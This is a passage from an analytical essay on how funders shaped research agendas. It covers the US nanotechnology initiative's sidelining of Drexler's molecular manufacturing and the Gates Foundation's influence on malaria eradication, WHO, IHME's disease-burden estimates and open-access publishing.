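The coalition also kept some of Drexler's imagery. In 1998 Neal Lane, who soon became Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces to Drexler's writings. As late as November 2003 a Texas congressman was looking forward to "an age of self-replication". Politicians seem to have funded a programme of chemistry and materials science partly because they had heard about something more dramatic. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, probably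 overstated his influence when it argued that without his vision nobody would have heard of nanotechnology and Congress would not have spent billions on it. Competition with Japan also mattered a good deal, and a participant told McCray that support from industry, especially chip-makers, was a "critical factor" in 2000.

### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

The drama became a liability in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that self-replicating machines could endanger humanity. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon molecules shaped like footballs, was among those who wanted to calm the public. He had been one of the initiative's most persuasive witnesses in Congress, and he credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the field.

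In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that assemblers were physically impossible. To control a reaction, a machine would have to hold the incoming atom and also manage the atoms around it. The machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

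Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. Atoms in a molecule already hold on to their neighbours, so a machine has to position only the molecule. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, also join molecules without fingers. *Chemical & Engineering News* published the letter that December with three further letters, and Rudy Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) reprints all four.

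Smalley took up the comparison, writing that enzymes work in water and that nothing that works in water can make silicon or steel. He asked Drexler to describe any chemistry he had that was as selective as an enzyme but worked without water. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said they would control reactions by positioning the molecules, since molecules that never meet cannot react in unwanted ways. If a particular reaction went wrong, a designer would choose another.

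Smalley made his best argument in his final letter. Two molecules must approach each other along a complicated path, with many atoms moving at once, and a machine's arm that pushes in a few directions cannot steer them all. Some reaction would follow, but usually the wrong one. He suspected that a machine could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions.

After setting aside the question of fingers, Drexler and Smalley disagreed mainly about how long that list was. Neither could settle it by argument. Drexler relied on calculations in his book, and Smalley on his experience as a chemist of how reactions go wrong. Smalley had also overstated his point about water. The National Research Council's reviewers later noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. Smalley ended by telling Drexler that "you and people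 around you have scared our children", after reading school essays in which pupils worried about nanobots spreading around the world.

### The study Congress did not order

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review and for some months in 2003 looked likely to get one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* required a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was technically feasible. If it was, the reviewers were to estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research agenda.

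The law that President Bush signed in December instead called for a one-time study of "molecular self-assembly", as recorded in the U.S. Code. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without anything to position them. There was little doubt about its feasibility, since it happens whenever water freezes. Analysts at Cientifica, a consultancy, assumed that the drafters had made a mistake. Howard Lovy, a journalist following the bill, disagreed in Nanobot's *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003), because the House text had named the subject correctly.

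The New Atlantis reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented nanotechnology companies, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The report is second-hand, and the magazine had taken Drexler's side. It is evidence that the alliance made the request, but not that the request determined the wording. The alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed talk of a plot. His explanation, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, was that "the legitimate scientific community" had no interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions".

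### The 2006 review

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, carried out the study. Its committee quickly confirmed that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices, and explained why complicated devices would be hard to make this way. Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If each part had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, about 90% of products with 1,000 parts would be free of faults, compared with fewer than 1 in 20,000 products with 100,000 parts.

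The committee then chose to consider systems that could build complex products with molecular precision, a question close to the one Congress had dropped. Researchers had already managed a few relevant steps. One group had used a microscope tip to carry out every stage of a simple chemical reaction, and another had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon. But the committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of a full manufacturing system. Drexler's analysis used accepted science, but it concerned tools that did not yet exist and was not a research plan. The committee compared it, not unfavorably, to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 writing on space rockets.

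The review committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to longer-term models. This was a sensible standard for public money, but a chemist with a laboratory could meet it much more easily than a theorist whose first demonstration required a new kind of tool. The Foresight Institute welcomed the review as a call for experiments, but the committee could not award grants.

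### Why molecular manufacturing lost its place

One explanation is that the idea was technically weak. The early criticism and the lack of experiments both support this. Scientists were sceptical before they had large federal budgets to protect, and in *Support for nanobots shrinking* (2003), Kevin Ausman, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice, said that nobody was working on Drexler's version experimentally or had the beginnings of a coherent plan. Ausman worked at Smalley's university, but the 2006 committee reached a similar judgement. Technical weakness does not explain as well why anyone would lobby against a feasibility study, which a weak idea should have failed. Opponents may have thought that merely holding an official study would give the idea undeserved standing.

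Drexler blamed fear of the catastrophe stories, and the views of his main opponent, Smalley, directly support this. Smalley had said that "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology, and Baum reports that Smalley believed talk of dangers threatened public support. Other researchers had watched the public turn against genetically modified food. However, McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's article influenced Congress in 2000, and spending continued to rise afterwards. The 2003 Act also kept a study of "responsible development" that covered self-replicating machines, the most frightening subject, which is hard to explain if the lobbyists wanted to keep frightening subjects out of the law.

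The third possibility is that established researchers simply wanted the money. The budget, the broad definition and the stagnant funding of the 1990s fit this. Lane and Kalil, who had backed the initiative from inside the White House, wrote that it benefited a wide range of sciences. But researchers could want money for chemistry without wanting to exclude Drexler, and the only reported lobbying against the study came from companies.

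The order of events helps separate these motives. Roco had his half-billion-dollar plan a year before Joy's article, so the alarm over the article cannot explain why the programme was so broad. The wish for a large coalition explains that better. Fear is a plausible motive for the later attacks, because advocates by then had a billion-dollar programme to defend and so had a reason to disown assemblers rather than just ignore them. The lack of experiments mattered throughout because it left Drexler with little to show a sceptical reviewer.

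### Was there less work on the original idea?

Molecular manufacturing clearly fell as a share of what people called nanotechnology. It is much less certain whether it was also displaced, meaning that the absolute amount of work fell, because nobody seems to have counted the researchers or papers before and after 2000. There was little work to displace, and some continued outside the initiative's main programmes. In 2007, John Randall of Zyvex Labs described in *Working Group Proceedings Nanotechnology Roadmap* how to cover the sites on a surface where atoms can bond and then uncover each one when needed.

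Adam Keiper of The New Atlantis wrote some years after the review that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the exploratory experiments that the committee had wanted. That may be slightly too strong, since in 2008 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began funding work at Zyvex on placing atoms precisely. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* doubted that money was the obstacle. The doubt is reasonable, because few experiments had happened in the 1990s either, when federal money was also missing but relations with mainstream scientists were less bitter.

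The answer also depends on what counts as research towards molecular manufacturing. In his 2003 letter, Drexler listed protein engineering, organic synthesis and the manipulation of atoms with microscope probes as progress towards it. These fields were eligible for the new money, so research that he considered useful probably grew. But he also wrote that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could never reach the goal, which needed engineers to design a whole system and develop parts to fit it. Smalley had recommended nanotechnology to Congress because it was "small science" for individual researchers. The initiative funded much of the research Drexler listed, but it did not fund a team to design the whole system.

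## Gates and the priorities of global health, 1999 to now

In 2007 the Gates Foundation called for the eradication of malaria, reviving a goal that most specialists had given up. It had already been one of the largest funders of malaria research for several years. Federal money for nanotechnology, by contrast, mostly did not support the goal of that field's founders.

### The size of the foundation

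Bill and Melinda Gates created the Gates Foundation in its present form in 2000 with wealth from Microsoft, though an earlier family foundation had begun giving to global health. By 2007 its global health grants came to $1.22 billion a year. *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) compares this with the World Health Organization's annual budget of roughly $1.65 billion. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $170 million that year across all its fields. In the late 1990s the world spent only about $84 million a year on malaria research, and the Gates Foundation helped to roughly triple that. McCoy and colleagues took the malaria estimate from a newspaper article, so it is approximate.

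The foundation has grown a great deal since. It plans to spend $9 billion a year for the next five years, whatever happens to the markets (Fortune, 2026). About 70% of the money goes to global health and the rest to education in the United States and farming in poorer countries, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gates Foundation sets $9 billion annual budget before 2045 closure*. In 2024, only the United States and Germany gave more development aid for health (de Bengy Puyvallée et al., 2025). In *My new deadline*, Gates promised to spend more than $200 billion over twenty years and to close the foundation on 31 December 2045.

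This breadth makes it a generalist funder, but it has less need than most to justify its choices to outsiders, because it doesn't raise money from the public or face voters. In 2009, its first guiding principle was that it was "driven by the interests and passions of the Gates family".

### How it chose problems

The Gates Foundation has said it looks for problems that matter greatly in poor countries but get "too little attention and funding". Many problems fit that description, and Gates narrowed the field by preferring new technology, above all vaccines. In Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Bill Gates* (2010), he argued that companies invest too little in inventions for poor people, who can't create a market for them. He also pointed out that three doses of a vaccine can protect a child for life.

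In 2003 Gates announced $200 million for a programme called Grand Challenges in Global Health. A board of scientists led by Harold Varmus, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), asked researchers around the world which scientific obstacles most held back health in poor countries. From more than 1,000 suggestions, the board chose 14 challenges, such as making vaccines that need no refrigeration and finding genetic ways to stop insects from spreading disease. Researchers then competed for grants to work on them. Scientists helped choose the challenges, but the foundation had already decided to look for scientific discoveries, which ruled out problems that no discovery would end, such as a shortage of nurses.

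Much more money went through partnerships that develop or buy medical products. A product development partnership is a non-profit that takes promising drugs or vaccines from universities and companies, pays for trials and tries to secure a low price. Between 1998 and 2007 the foundation awarded $202 million to the Medicines for Malaria Venture, $309 million to the Aeras Global TB Vaccine Foundation and nearly $950 million to PATH, a Seattle non-profit that develops health technologies. It also awarded $1.5 billion to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, starting with $750 million in 1999. Gavi's purchases gave manufacturers a reason to finish developing a vaccine, since they could now expect a buyer. Outsiders could also follow the progress of product development, because candidate vaccines pass through numbered phases of trials.

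### The return of malaria eradication

WHO had tried to eradicate malaria once before, in a campaign that began in 1955 and relied heavily on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Malaria disappeared from much of Europe and parts of the Americas, but the campaign left out most of tropical Africa. Mosquitoes became resistant, money ran short, and WHO gave up the goal in 1969. Most specialists then worked on control, which means keeping illness and deaths low without expecting to eliminate the parasite everywhere. In 1998, a new international partnership, Roll Back Malaria, still aimed only to halve the burden of the disease by 2010.

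In October 2007 Melinda Gates told a meeting of malaria specialists in Seattle that "any goal short of eradicating malaria is accepting malaria". According to Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria*, the global health community had until then been cautious about making eradication its ultimate aim, but much of it adopted that aim afterwards. Within months, however, the head of WHO's malaria programme complained that the foundation's dominance risked stifling the diversity of views among malaria scientists.

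Mark Suzman, now the foundation's chief executive, wrote in the *2023 Gates Foundation Annual Letter* that the staff then "plotted backwards" from zero cases. They asked which steps would get the world there and which of those were unlikely to happen without the foundation.

Aiming to eradicate malaria, rather than control it, changes which research matters. Control programmes mainly need to treat sick people, especially young children, who are the most likely to die. Eradication also requires finding people who carry the parasite but feel well, because mosquitoes can pick it up from them. A drug should therefore kill the forms of the parasite that infect mosquitoes as well as cure the fever, ideally in a single dose. *Plasmodium vivax* kills fewer people than the main African species, but it becomes much more important when the goal is eradication because it can lie dormant in the liver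 for months and then cause a new infection. A vaccine that stopped people from infecting mosquitoes could be worth developing even if it did nothing for the people who received it.

More than 200 scientists set out these needs in a consultation called malERA, which published its research agenda in 2011. Pedro Alonso, the malaria researcher who led it, later ran WHO's malaria programme. The agenda is good evidence that the new goal changed what specialists said the field should study, but weaker evidence of what they would have chosen themselves, because the foundation had set the question and helped to fund the consultation. Some of the research was also already under way, including work on mosquito genetics that the Grand Challenges had supported.

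Supporters of malaria eradication argue that control can never end, because parasites and mosquitoes keep evolving resistance and somebody must keep paying for new drugs and insecticides. Critics doubt that eradication is achievable. A WHO advisory group concluded in 2019 that with existing tools Africa would still have 11 million cases a year in 2050, even on optimistic assumptions, and it declined to set a target date.

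The results so far make a stronger case for controlling malaria than for eradicating it. Suzman reports that the death rate from malaria fell by nearly half between 2000 and 2020, while bed nets and better drugs, the ordinary tools of control, became far more common. But allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) reports an estimated 282 million cases worldwide in 2024, nine million more than the year before. Gates still hopes to see malaria eradicated by the time the foundation closes, and thinks this will probably depend on new ways of reducing mosquito populations.

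### Counting the grants

McCoy and colleagues made the first detailed attempt to work out what the foundation was paying for. They used the foundation's websites to record every global health grant from January 1998 to December 2007, and found 1,094 grants worth $8.95 billion. When the foundation reorganised its site partway through their work, some values changed and a few grants vanished, so they rebuilt their database. They then classified each grant by the location and type of its recipient, its activity and the disease it addressed, dividing the money equally when a grant fitted several categories.

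| Location of first recipient | Amount awarded | Share of all funding | Share excluding supranational bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supranational bodies, such as WHO and Gavi | $3.62 billion | 40% | – |
| United States | $4.39 billion | 49% | 82% |
| Europe and other high-income countries | $0.70 billion | 8% | 13% |
| Low- and middle-income countries | $0.24 billion | 3% | 5% |

Twenty organisations shared 65% of the money. Only 12 of the 231 grants to universities went to low- and middle-income countries. Research and development and basic science received $3.27 billion, or 37% of the total, mostly for vaccines and microbicides (products such as gels meant to block sexually transmitted infections). A slightly larger share, 42%, paid for delivering health care or supplying existing drugs, vaccines and other goods. McCoy and colleagues estimated that at least half of all the funding was connected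 with vaccination.

They also wrote that the foundation seemed to award grants largely through personal networks, without transparent and independent peer review. They had little direct evidence about this, since the websites did not explain how the foundation chose its grantees.

### Disease burden and the grantees' reply

In the same issue, The Lancet's editorial *What has the Gates Foundation done for global health?* (2009) praised the foundation for bringing money and ambition to the field but objected that its grants did not reflect the burden of disease among the poorest people. Scientists had told the journal that large grants were distorting health programmes. In some areas, for example, officials and health workers had reason to concentrate on malaria even though other diseases did more harm. The editorial gave no figures for this distortion.

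The grants did favor infectious diseases. HIV/AIDS received 17.9% of the money and malaria 13.7%, compared with 2.7% for malnutrition and 2.0% for maternal health. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* reports that more than 97% of the foundation's global health spending went to infectious diseases. The editorial's complaint about tuberculosis is less convincing. It relied on an earlier study that had found relatively little money for the disease, but in McCoy and colleagues' larger sample tuberculosis received 10.8%, not far behind malaria.

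Disease burden is also an incomplete guide to how one funder should spend its money. If governments already pay for maternity care, a foundation may do more good by funding work on a disease they ignore. Research on some diseases is also closer to a useful discovery. McCoy and colleagues accepted both points and said that nobody could judge the foundation's priorities without looking at other funders. The argument about other funders works poorly for HIV, the largest category, because the US government was already spending far more on it.

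McCoy and colleagues also questioned whether a vaccine was always the right answer. They gave the example of rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, and suggested treating it as a problem of clean water and sanitation. Gates counts the rotavirus vaccine among the foundation's successes and says it helped reduce children's deaths from diarrhoea by 75%. Water and medical care improved too, so the vaccine can't be credited with the whole decline. But a vaccine can reach children years before a government builds sewers, and a funder can pay for it without having to reform the government.

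Nine malaria researchers with large Gates grants replied a few weeks later in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* (Targett, Alonso and colleagues, 2009). They called it a serious flaw to count only the first recipient of each grant. Six of their own programmes appeared in the data as European or American, but all six were partnerships with institutions in countries where malaria is common, and most of the money went on to those countries. They also rejected the claim about personal networks, saying that the foundation's project officers were helpful but its reviews had been rigorous.

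The reply is persuasive about where the money ended up. McCoy and colleagues had acknowledged the problem, and it affects their results for Gavi as well as for universities. But their figures are still a useful measure of who held the grants. An institution in London or Seattle that passes on most of a grant can still write the proposal, choose the partners and report to the funder. The reply also has to be read with its writers' interest in defending their patron in mind. Jeremy Youde, a political scientist, told Undark in *The Gates Foundation's Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews* that a "Bill Chill" makes grantees reluctant to criticise the foundation.

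### Grants to the World Health Organization

In a 2025 study in BMJ Global Health, researchers at Queen Mary University of London identified 640 Gates Foundation grants to WHO between 2000 and 2024, worth $5.5 billion. The BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, reports that $3.2 billion of this went to polio and $2.9 billion to vaccine programmes and related projects, two categories that overlap. Strengthening health systems received $37.4 million, or 0.7%, and water and sanitation received $11.8 million.

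Polio stands out for its funding even among infectious diseases. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* puts funding for mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria, at $296.9 million, less than a tenth of the sum for polio. Because polio now affects very few people, this spending makes more sense as part of an eradication campaign than as a response to present illness. In such a campaign, the last cases are the most expensive to find, and the reward comes only if none are left. The risk is that eradication never succeeds. Health agencies originally aimed to eradicate polio by 2000, but it is still endemic in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

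The foundation provided 9.5% of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023, a share that matters more because WHO can't spend most of the rest as it likes. Member states' mandatory dues supplied 75% of its revenue in the early 1970s. Voluntary contributions now supply about 90%, and donors earmark roughly nine-tenths of those for specific purposes. A subject that no large donor cares about becomes what the researchers call a "pocket of poverty" in WHO's budget.

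They put much of the blame on member states, which for four decades failed to raise their dues in line with WHO's needs. The foundation largely agrees, and a spokesperson told CIDRAP that governments should be the ones to fund and lead WHO. The foundation's influence over WHO thus owes as much to the shortfall in dues as to its own giving. In 2022 member states agreed to raise their dues gradually from 16% of the core budget in 2020–21 to half by 2030–31.

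### Research that might not have happened

The strongest argument for the foundation is that some of the research it funded probably had no other sponsor. Meningitis A used to cause large epidemics across a belt of Africa south of the Sahara. In 2001 the foundation awarded PATH $70 million to help eliminate them. Large manufacturers would not make a vaccine at a price African governments could afford, so PATH and WHO worked with the Serum Institute of India, which produced one for less than 50 cents a dose. Countries began using it in 2010, and meningitis A almost disappeared from the region.

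A tuberculosis vaccine from the drug company GSK showed promising results in a mid-sized trial, but in 2020 GSK licensed it to a Gates-funded institute instead of running the final trial itself. That final trial began in 2024 and could lead to the first new tuberculosis vaccine in over a century.

The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, is a more mixed case. GSK and the US Army began developing it in the 1980s, before Gates gave any money. The foundation paid for much of the testing in African children, including through a $107.6 million grant to PATH in 2005. WHO recommended the vaccine in 2021, and allAfrica's *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress* (2026) reports that it is beginning to show measurable results. The vaccine would have existed in a laboratory without the foundation, but it's hard to see who else would have paid to test it on that scale.

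None of this rules out distortion. Health-systems research and work on the social causes of disease almost certainly received a smaller share of funding as money for vaccines grew. But none of these studies shows displacement, and McCoy and colleagues found $1.02 billion in funding for applied research on health services and public health. Displacement seems more likely in clinics than in laboratories, because a country with few doctors can't easily replace one who leaves to run a malaria programme.

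Other funders often followed the foundation. The Lancet's editorial credited the foundation's advocacy with making the NIH take international health far more seriously. *News* (2012) in the Journal of Global Health reports that the foundation joined aid agencies, WHO and 13 drug companies that year in pledging nearly $800 million to fight ten tropical diseases. The companies also agreed to open their collections of potential drugs to outside researchers. The foundation helped create the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, but provides only about 6% of its money.

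Some of this crowding in was deliberate. *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* counts $3.55 billion in grants to British organisations between 1997 and 2024, $627 million to French ones and $577 million to German ones, and argues that part of this giving helped shape policy and public debate in those countries. Katerini Storeng, an anthropologist at the University of Oslo, told Undark that the foundation's lobbying helped keep the three governments paying for Gavi and the Global Fund, and that their contributions eventually outpaced its own. These accounts are stronger evidence of crowding in than the pledges alone, because they describe how the foundation influenced the other funders. But they can't show how much those governments would have given anyway, and AIDS and malaria were already rising on governments' agendas around 2000.

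Governments can also withdraw funding they were persuaded to give. Rich countries have recently cut tens of billions of dollars from health and development, according to the Gates Foundation's *The road to 2045* (2026), and deaths from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria rose in 2025. Gates has said that no foundation can fill such a gap, and that the world will not eradicate polio without American money.

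## Gates and the standards of evidence in global health

Critics who said that the Gates Foundation's grants did not match the burden of disease needed a way to measure that burden. The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which Christopher Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of WHO introduced in a study for the World Bank's 1993 report on health. The foundation did not help invent the DALY, but since 2007 it has been the main funder of the institute that produces the best-known DALY estimates. Its money has also affected who could review malaria research and how grantees publish.

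### Counting lost years of health

One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Researchers add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, after multiplying each year of poor health by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Suppose that in one year a disease kills one newborn and leaves 100 other people in pain with a weight of 0.2. Mathers (2020) explains in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization* that WHO counts a newborn's death as 92 lost years, based on a projection of the best life expectancy in 2050. The death therefore adds 92 DALYs and the pain adds 100 × 0.2 = 20, for a total of 112.

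These figures depend on value judgements. The early studies discounted future years by 3% a year, which would cut the baby's 92 years to about 31 and make the pain count for three times as much relative to the death. They also gave less weight to years lived in early childhood and old age. Researchers dropped both adjustments in the study of disease burden for 2010.

Measuring lost health in a single unit lets a health minister compare malaria with depression, which death counts don't allow. The 1993 results surprised many officials because mental disorders and road accidents ranked among the leading causes of lost health. *Metric partnerships* (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2020) describes how, until then, separate WHO programmes had each estimated the toll of their own disease and tended to overestimate it. Studying all causes together limits this overestimation because the deaths assigned to each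 cause must add up to the total.

But researchers assign DALYs to diseases and injuries, not to problems such as a shortage of midwives. The harm from that shortage appears under maternal deaths, birth injuries and infections, so a donor looking for the largest item in the table won't see the shortage itself. The contribution of a better clinic is also much harder to measure than that of a vaccine, because the clinic prevents a few DALYs from each of many conditions instead of many from one.

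### The institute in Seattle

Murray moved to WHO in 1998 and helped rank its member states' health systems in 2000, which angered governments that scored badly. After leaving in 2003, he argued that WHO could not produce neutral statistics, because member states pressed it to accept poor data and the figures reflected on its own departments. In 2007 the Gates Foundation gave $105 million over ten years to establish the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, with Murray as director. *Why They Are Different*, a comparison of WHO and IHME estimates, reports a further Gates award of $279 million in 2017.

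IHME published its first full study in *The Lancet* in 2012, covering 291 diseases and injuries, and the foundation then required an update every year. No other group published such detailed estimates so often. WHO continued to make its own estimates of deaths, but took most of its figures for non-fatal illness from IHME. In 2018 the two organisations agreed to move towards a single study. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had been on IHME's founding board.

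To cover every country, IHME has to estimate many missing figures from data on similar countries, a method called imputation. It has done this for malaria in the Central African Republic, where civil war disrupted disease surveillance. IHME argues that people often take a missing estimate to mean there is no problem. WHO and the World Bank also impute data, but less readily. In 2018 the Bank decided not to use IHME's estimates in an index of countries' health and education, partly because ministers could not trace the numbers back to their own data. The Bank's staff also worried that governments would have less reason to pay for better data collection if the gaps were already filled.

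### Models that outsiders could not rerun

The best-known disagreement between IHME and WHO was over malaria. For 2010, IHME estimated 1.24 million deaths and WHO estimated 655,000. About three-quarters of the gap came from deaths among people aged five and over, which IHME put at 524,000 and WHO at about 92,000. In many places where malaria is common, no doctor certifies the cause of death, so researchers rely on "verbal autopsies", interviews with relatives about the dead person's symptoms. Many infections cause fever, and IHME attributed more deaths involving fever to malaria than WHO did. An expert meeting at WHO, itself a party to the dispute, concluded that this explained IHME's high figures for adults.

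Tichenor and Sridhar suggest that the foundation's interest in eradicating malaria may have influenced the estimate. They offer no direct evidence, and some other differences between IHME's and WHO's estimates point the opposite way. IHME estimated 850,000 deaths from pneumonia in children under five, while WHO's experts estimated 1.4 million. Vaccines can partly prevent pneumonia, so a funder of vaccines would presumably have preferred the larger number.

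Concerned about such gaps, the foundation brought the two groups together. Participants at the meeting recommended running both groups' methods with different kinds of data left out, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the data and how much from the methods. According to Mathers, the comparison never happened because IHME would not share its datasets or software. He also reports that five of the nine outside members of the 2010 study's core team left because IHME refused them access to data or a say in important decisions about methods. Mathers ran WHO's competing estimates, so he is not neutral. But researchers comparing child mortality estimates publicly described the same difficulty getting IHME's data, and ten months after IHME's paper appeared they still had no date for receiving it.

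IHME has answered that some of its data is confidential and that its academic status protects it from political pressure. In 2016 it also committed to new reporting guidelines that it had helped WHO to write, and it has since published code and a catalogue of its sources. Mathers accepts that this was a considerable improvement, but says that outsiders still cannot fully reproduce a result, and that IHME refused to give UN analysts the data even with the confidential parts removed. His account also supports some of Murray's case against WHO. Departments there sometimes interpreted data to make progress look better or a problem look more urgent, and governments sometimes pressed for changes. Mathers remembers only one occasion when senior managers did not fully resist.

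Frequent revisions can also mislead governments. IHME's estimate of global deaths from opioid dependence rose from 86,200 to 109,500 between two annual studies, mainly because IHME had left prescription opioids out of the first and had not documented the omission. A minister could easily have mistaken the correction for an epidemic. And no model can make up for very poor records. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, a 2026 critique, cites a Nigerian analysis in which two sets of maternal health records agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

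### The Kochi memo

By early 2008 some scientists were saying privately that the foundation was "creating its own W.H.O.", often citing IHME as an example. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) reported this in The New York Times, along with a leaked memo that Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme, had sent to WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, late in 2007. In February 2008 the memo went to the heads of several other departments with a question about whether they were having similar struggles.

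Kochi accepted that the foundation's money was crucial but warned of "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences". He wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their research funding was linked to that of others in the group. Each therefore had "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others", he argued, and WHO was finding it harder to get independent reviews of research proposals. He called the foundation's decision-making "a closed internal process" that was "accountable to none other than itself", and accused it of pressing WHO to turn the research it funded into policy.

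Reviewers can become scarce in this way even if everyone behaves honestly. In a field of 60 specialists split into ten separately funded teams of six, a proposal from one team would have 54 possible reviewers with no stake in it. If a funder brought eight of the teams into one consortium, a proposal from any of those eight would have only 12. The funder could look outside the field, but those reviewers would know the subject less well, which is the difficulty Müller described in European grant review.

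The foundation's early malaria grants were large enough to change a research agenda. Walgate reported in *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health* that the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had received $40 million for malaria, twenty times what it would normally call a large grant. At the time, just three experts made the key recommendations on about $550 million a year of the foundation's spending.

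Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, replied that it did not "hold captive" the scientists it supported and that "we encourage a lot of external review". Chan's spokeswoman said the memo was one department's view, and that WHO's policy committees included people who received no Gates money. Amir Attaran, a health-policy expert at the University of Ottawa, called the memo "dead right" and said the Gates-financed policy groups he had dealt with were cowed into groupthink. But he believed scientists feared the foundation's malaria chief, Regina Rabinovich, rather than the foundation itself. Yamada called his description of her "unfortunate and inaccurate".

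Kochi had a record of quarrelling with donors and lost an earlier post at WHO partly for offending some of them. His own use of evidence also drew criticism. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) quotes the blog Aid Watch, which accused him of rushing a dubious report to the press two weeks before the memo became public. The report credited nets and new drugs with cutting child deaths by more than half in three African countries. Aid Watch complained mainly that Bill and Melinda Gates were still repeating the figures a year later.

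### The treatment behind the memo

Kochi's example was intermittent preventive treatment in infants, or IPTi. Health workers give all babies, infected or not, a dose of an older malaria drug, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, at routine vaccination visits. In the first trial, published in 2001, the treatment cut malaria episodes among Tanzanian infants by 59%. The foundation then funded a consortium to run more trials and get the treatment into policy. For *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* (2018), D'Souza and Parkhurst interviewed 29 people from the foundation, the research teams, WHO and its advisory committees about what followed.

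The consortium had planned to have enough evidence for a WHO recommendation by the end of 2005. One interviewee recalled that its members called decision day the "green line", and took this to mean that WHO would approve. A WHO panel supported IPTi in 2006, but new trials then reported severe adverse reactions, and in October 2007 the panel declined to recommend it for general use. Across the trials, IPTi reduced malaria by only about 30% on average. Meanwhile, the foundation had asked the US Institute of Medicine for a separate review, and in 2008 the institute called IPTi "worthy of further investment". Some interviewees felt that this undermined WHO.

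WHO's panel finally backed IPTi in April 2009. According to D'Souza's *Evidence use for global health policy development* (2018), Kochi had taken early retirement by then, and by 2010 Robert Newman, a former member of the consortium, had replaced him. The foundation also paid for WHO to redesign how it took advice on malaria. D'Souza gives no evidence that the foundation arranged Kochi's departure or Newman's appointment, though these events look bad for it. Interviewees from both organisations doubted that the foundation's pressure had changed the decision on IPTi. D'Souza had managed another Gates-funded malaria consortium and worked for WHO's malaria programme, so she knew the people involved well but was not an outsider.

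Two facts suggest that linked funding had not captured WHO's reviewers. The panel turned down IPTi in 2007, when the pressure was strong. The foundation also funded trials of a similar treatment, monthly doses for young children during the malaria season, which WHO approved in 2012 with little argument. That treatment prevented about 75% of cases, and the researchers had not formed a consortium to campaign for it. The dispute over IPTi therefore seems to have come more from weaker results and from scientists acting as advocates than from the source of their money. WHO had added to the confusion by letting its own staff join the consortium whose evidence it would judge.

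The foundation's scientists may also have been right about the treatment, IPTi. GiveWell, which advises donors on where their money will do the most good, described it in *IPTi for malaria* as apparently "highly effective" and underused. *Perception of Malaria Chemoprevention Interventions in Infants and Children* reports, however, that the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana and Senegal tried IPTi and decided against it, partly because of unconvincing results and practical difficulties. Sierra Leone was the only country using it routinely.

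Kochi's wider charge, that linked funding was making it harder to get independent reviews of research proposals, remains untested. The IPTi case involved a WHO panel judging finished trials, not proposals. Testing the charge would require knowing who reviewed each proposal and which grants the reviewers held.

WHO's new malaria committee, which first met in 2012, dealt with part of the problem. *Strengthening the policy setting process for global malaria control and elimination* (D'Souza and Newman, 2012) explains that WHO invited open applications and an outside panel chose 15 members from 100 candidates. WHO publishes the members' interests, which shows who has a conflict but doesn't increase the number of experts without one. Most discussion happens in public, but members draft their recommendations in private to avoid pressure.

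### Open access and preprints

The foundation changed publishing more directly, by writing rules into its grant agreements. From 2015 it required grantees to make their articles free to read on publication, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and to share the underlying data. Many of the most selective journals did not then allow this, so researchers had to choose between their funder's rules and the journals that would help their careers. The Gates Foundation's *2025 Open Access Policy Grantee Guide* says that since January 2025 grantees have had to post a preprint, a version of the paper made public before a journal has reviewed it. It tells those who miss that step to deposit the accepted manuscript in an open archive. The foundation has also stopped paying journals' open-access fees, which averaged about $3,000 an article and could reach $12,000.

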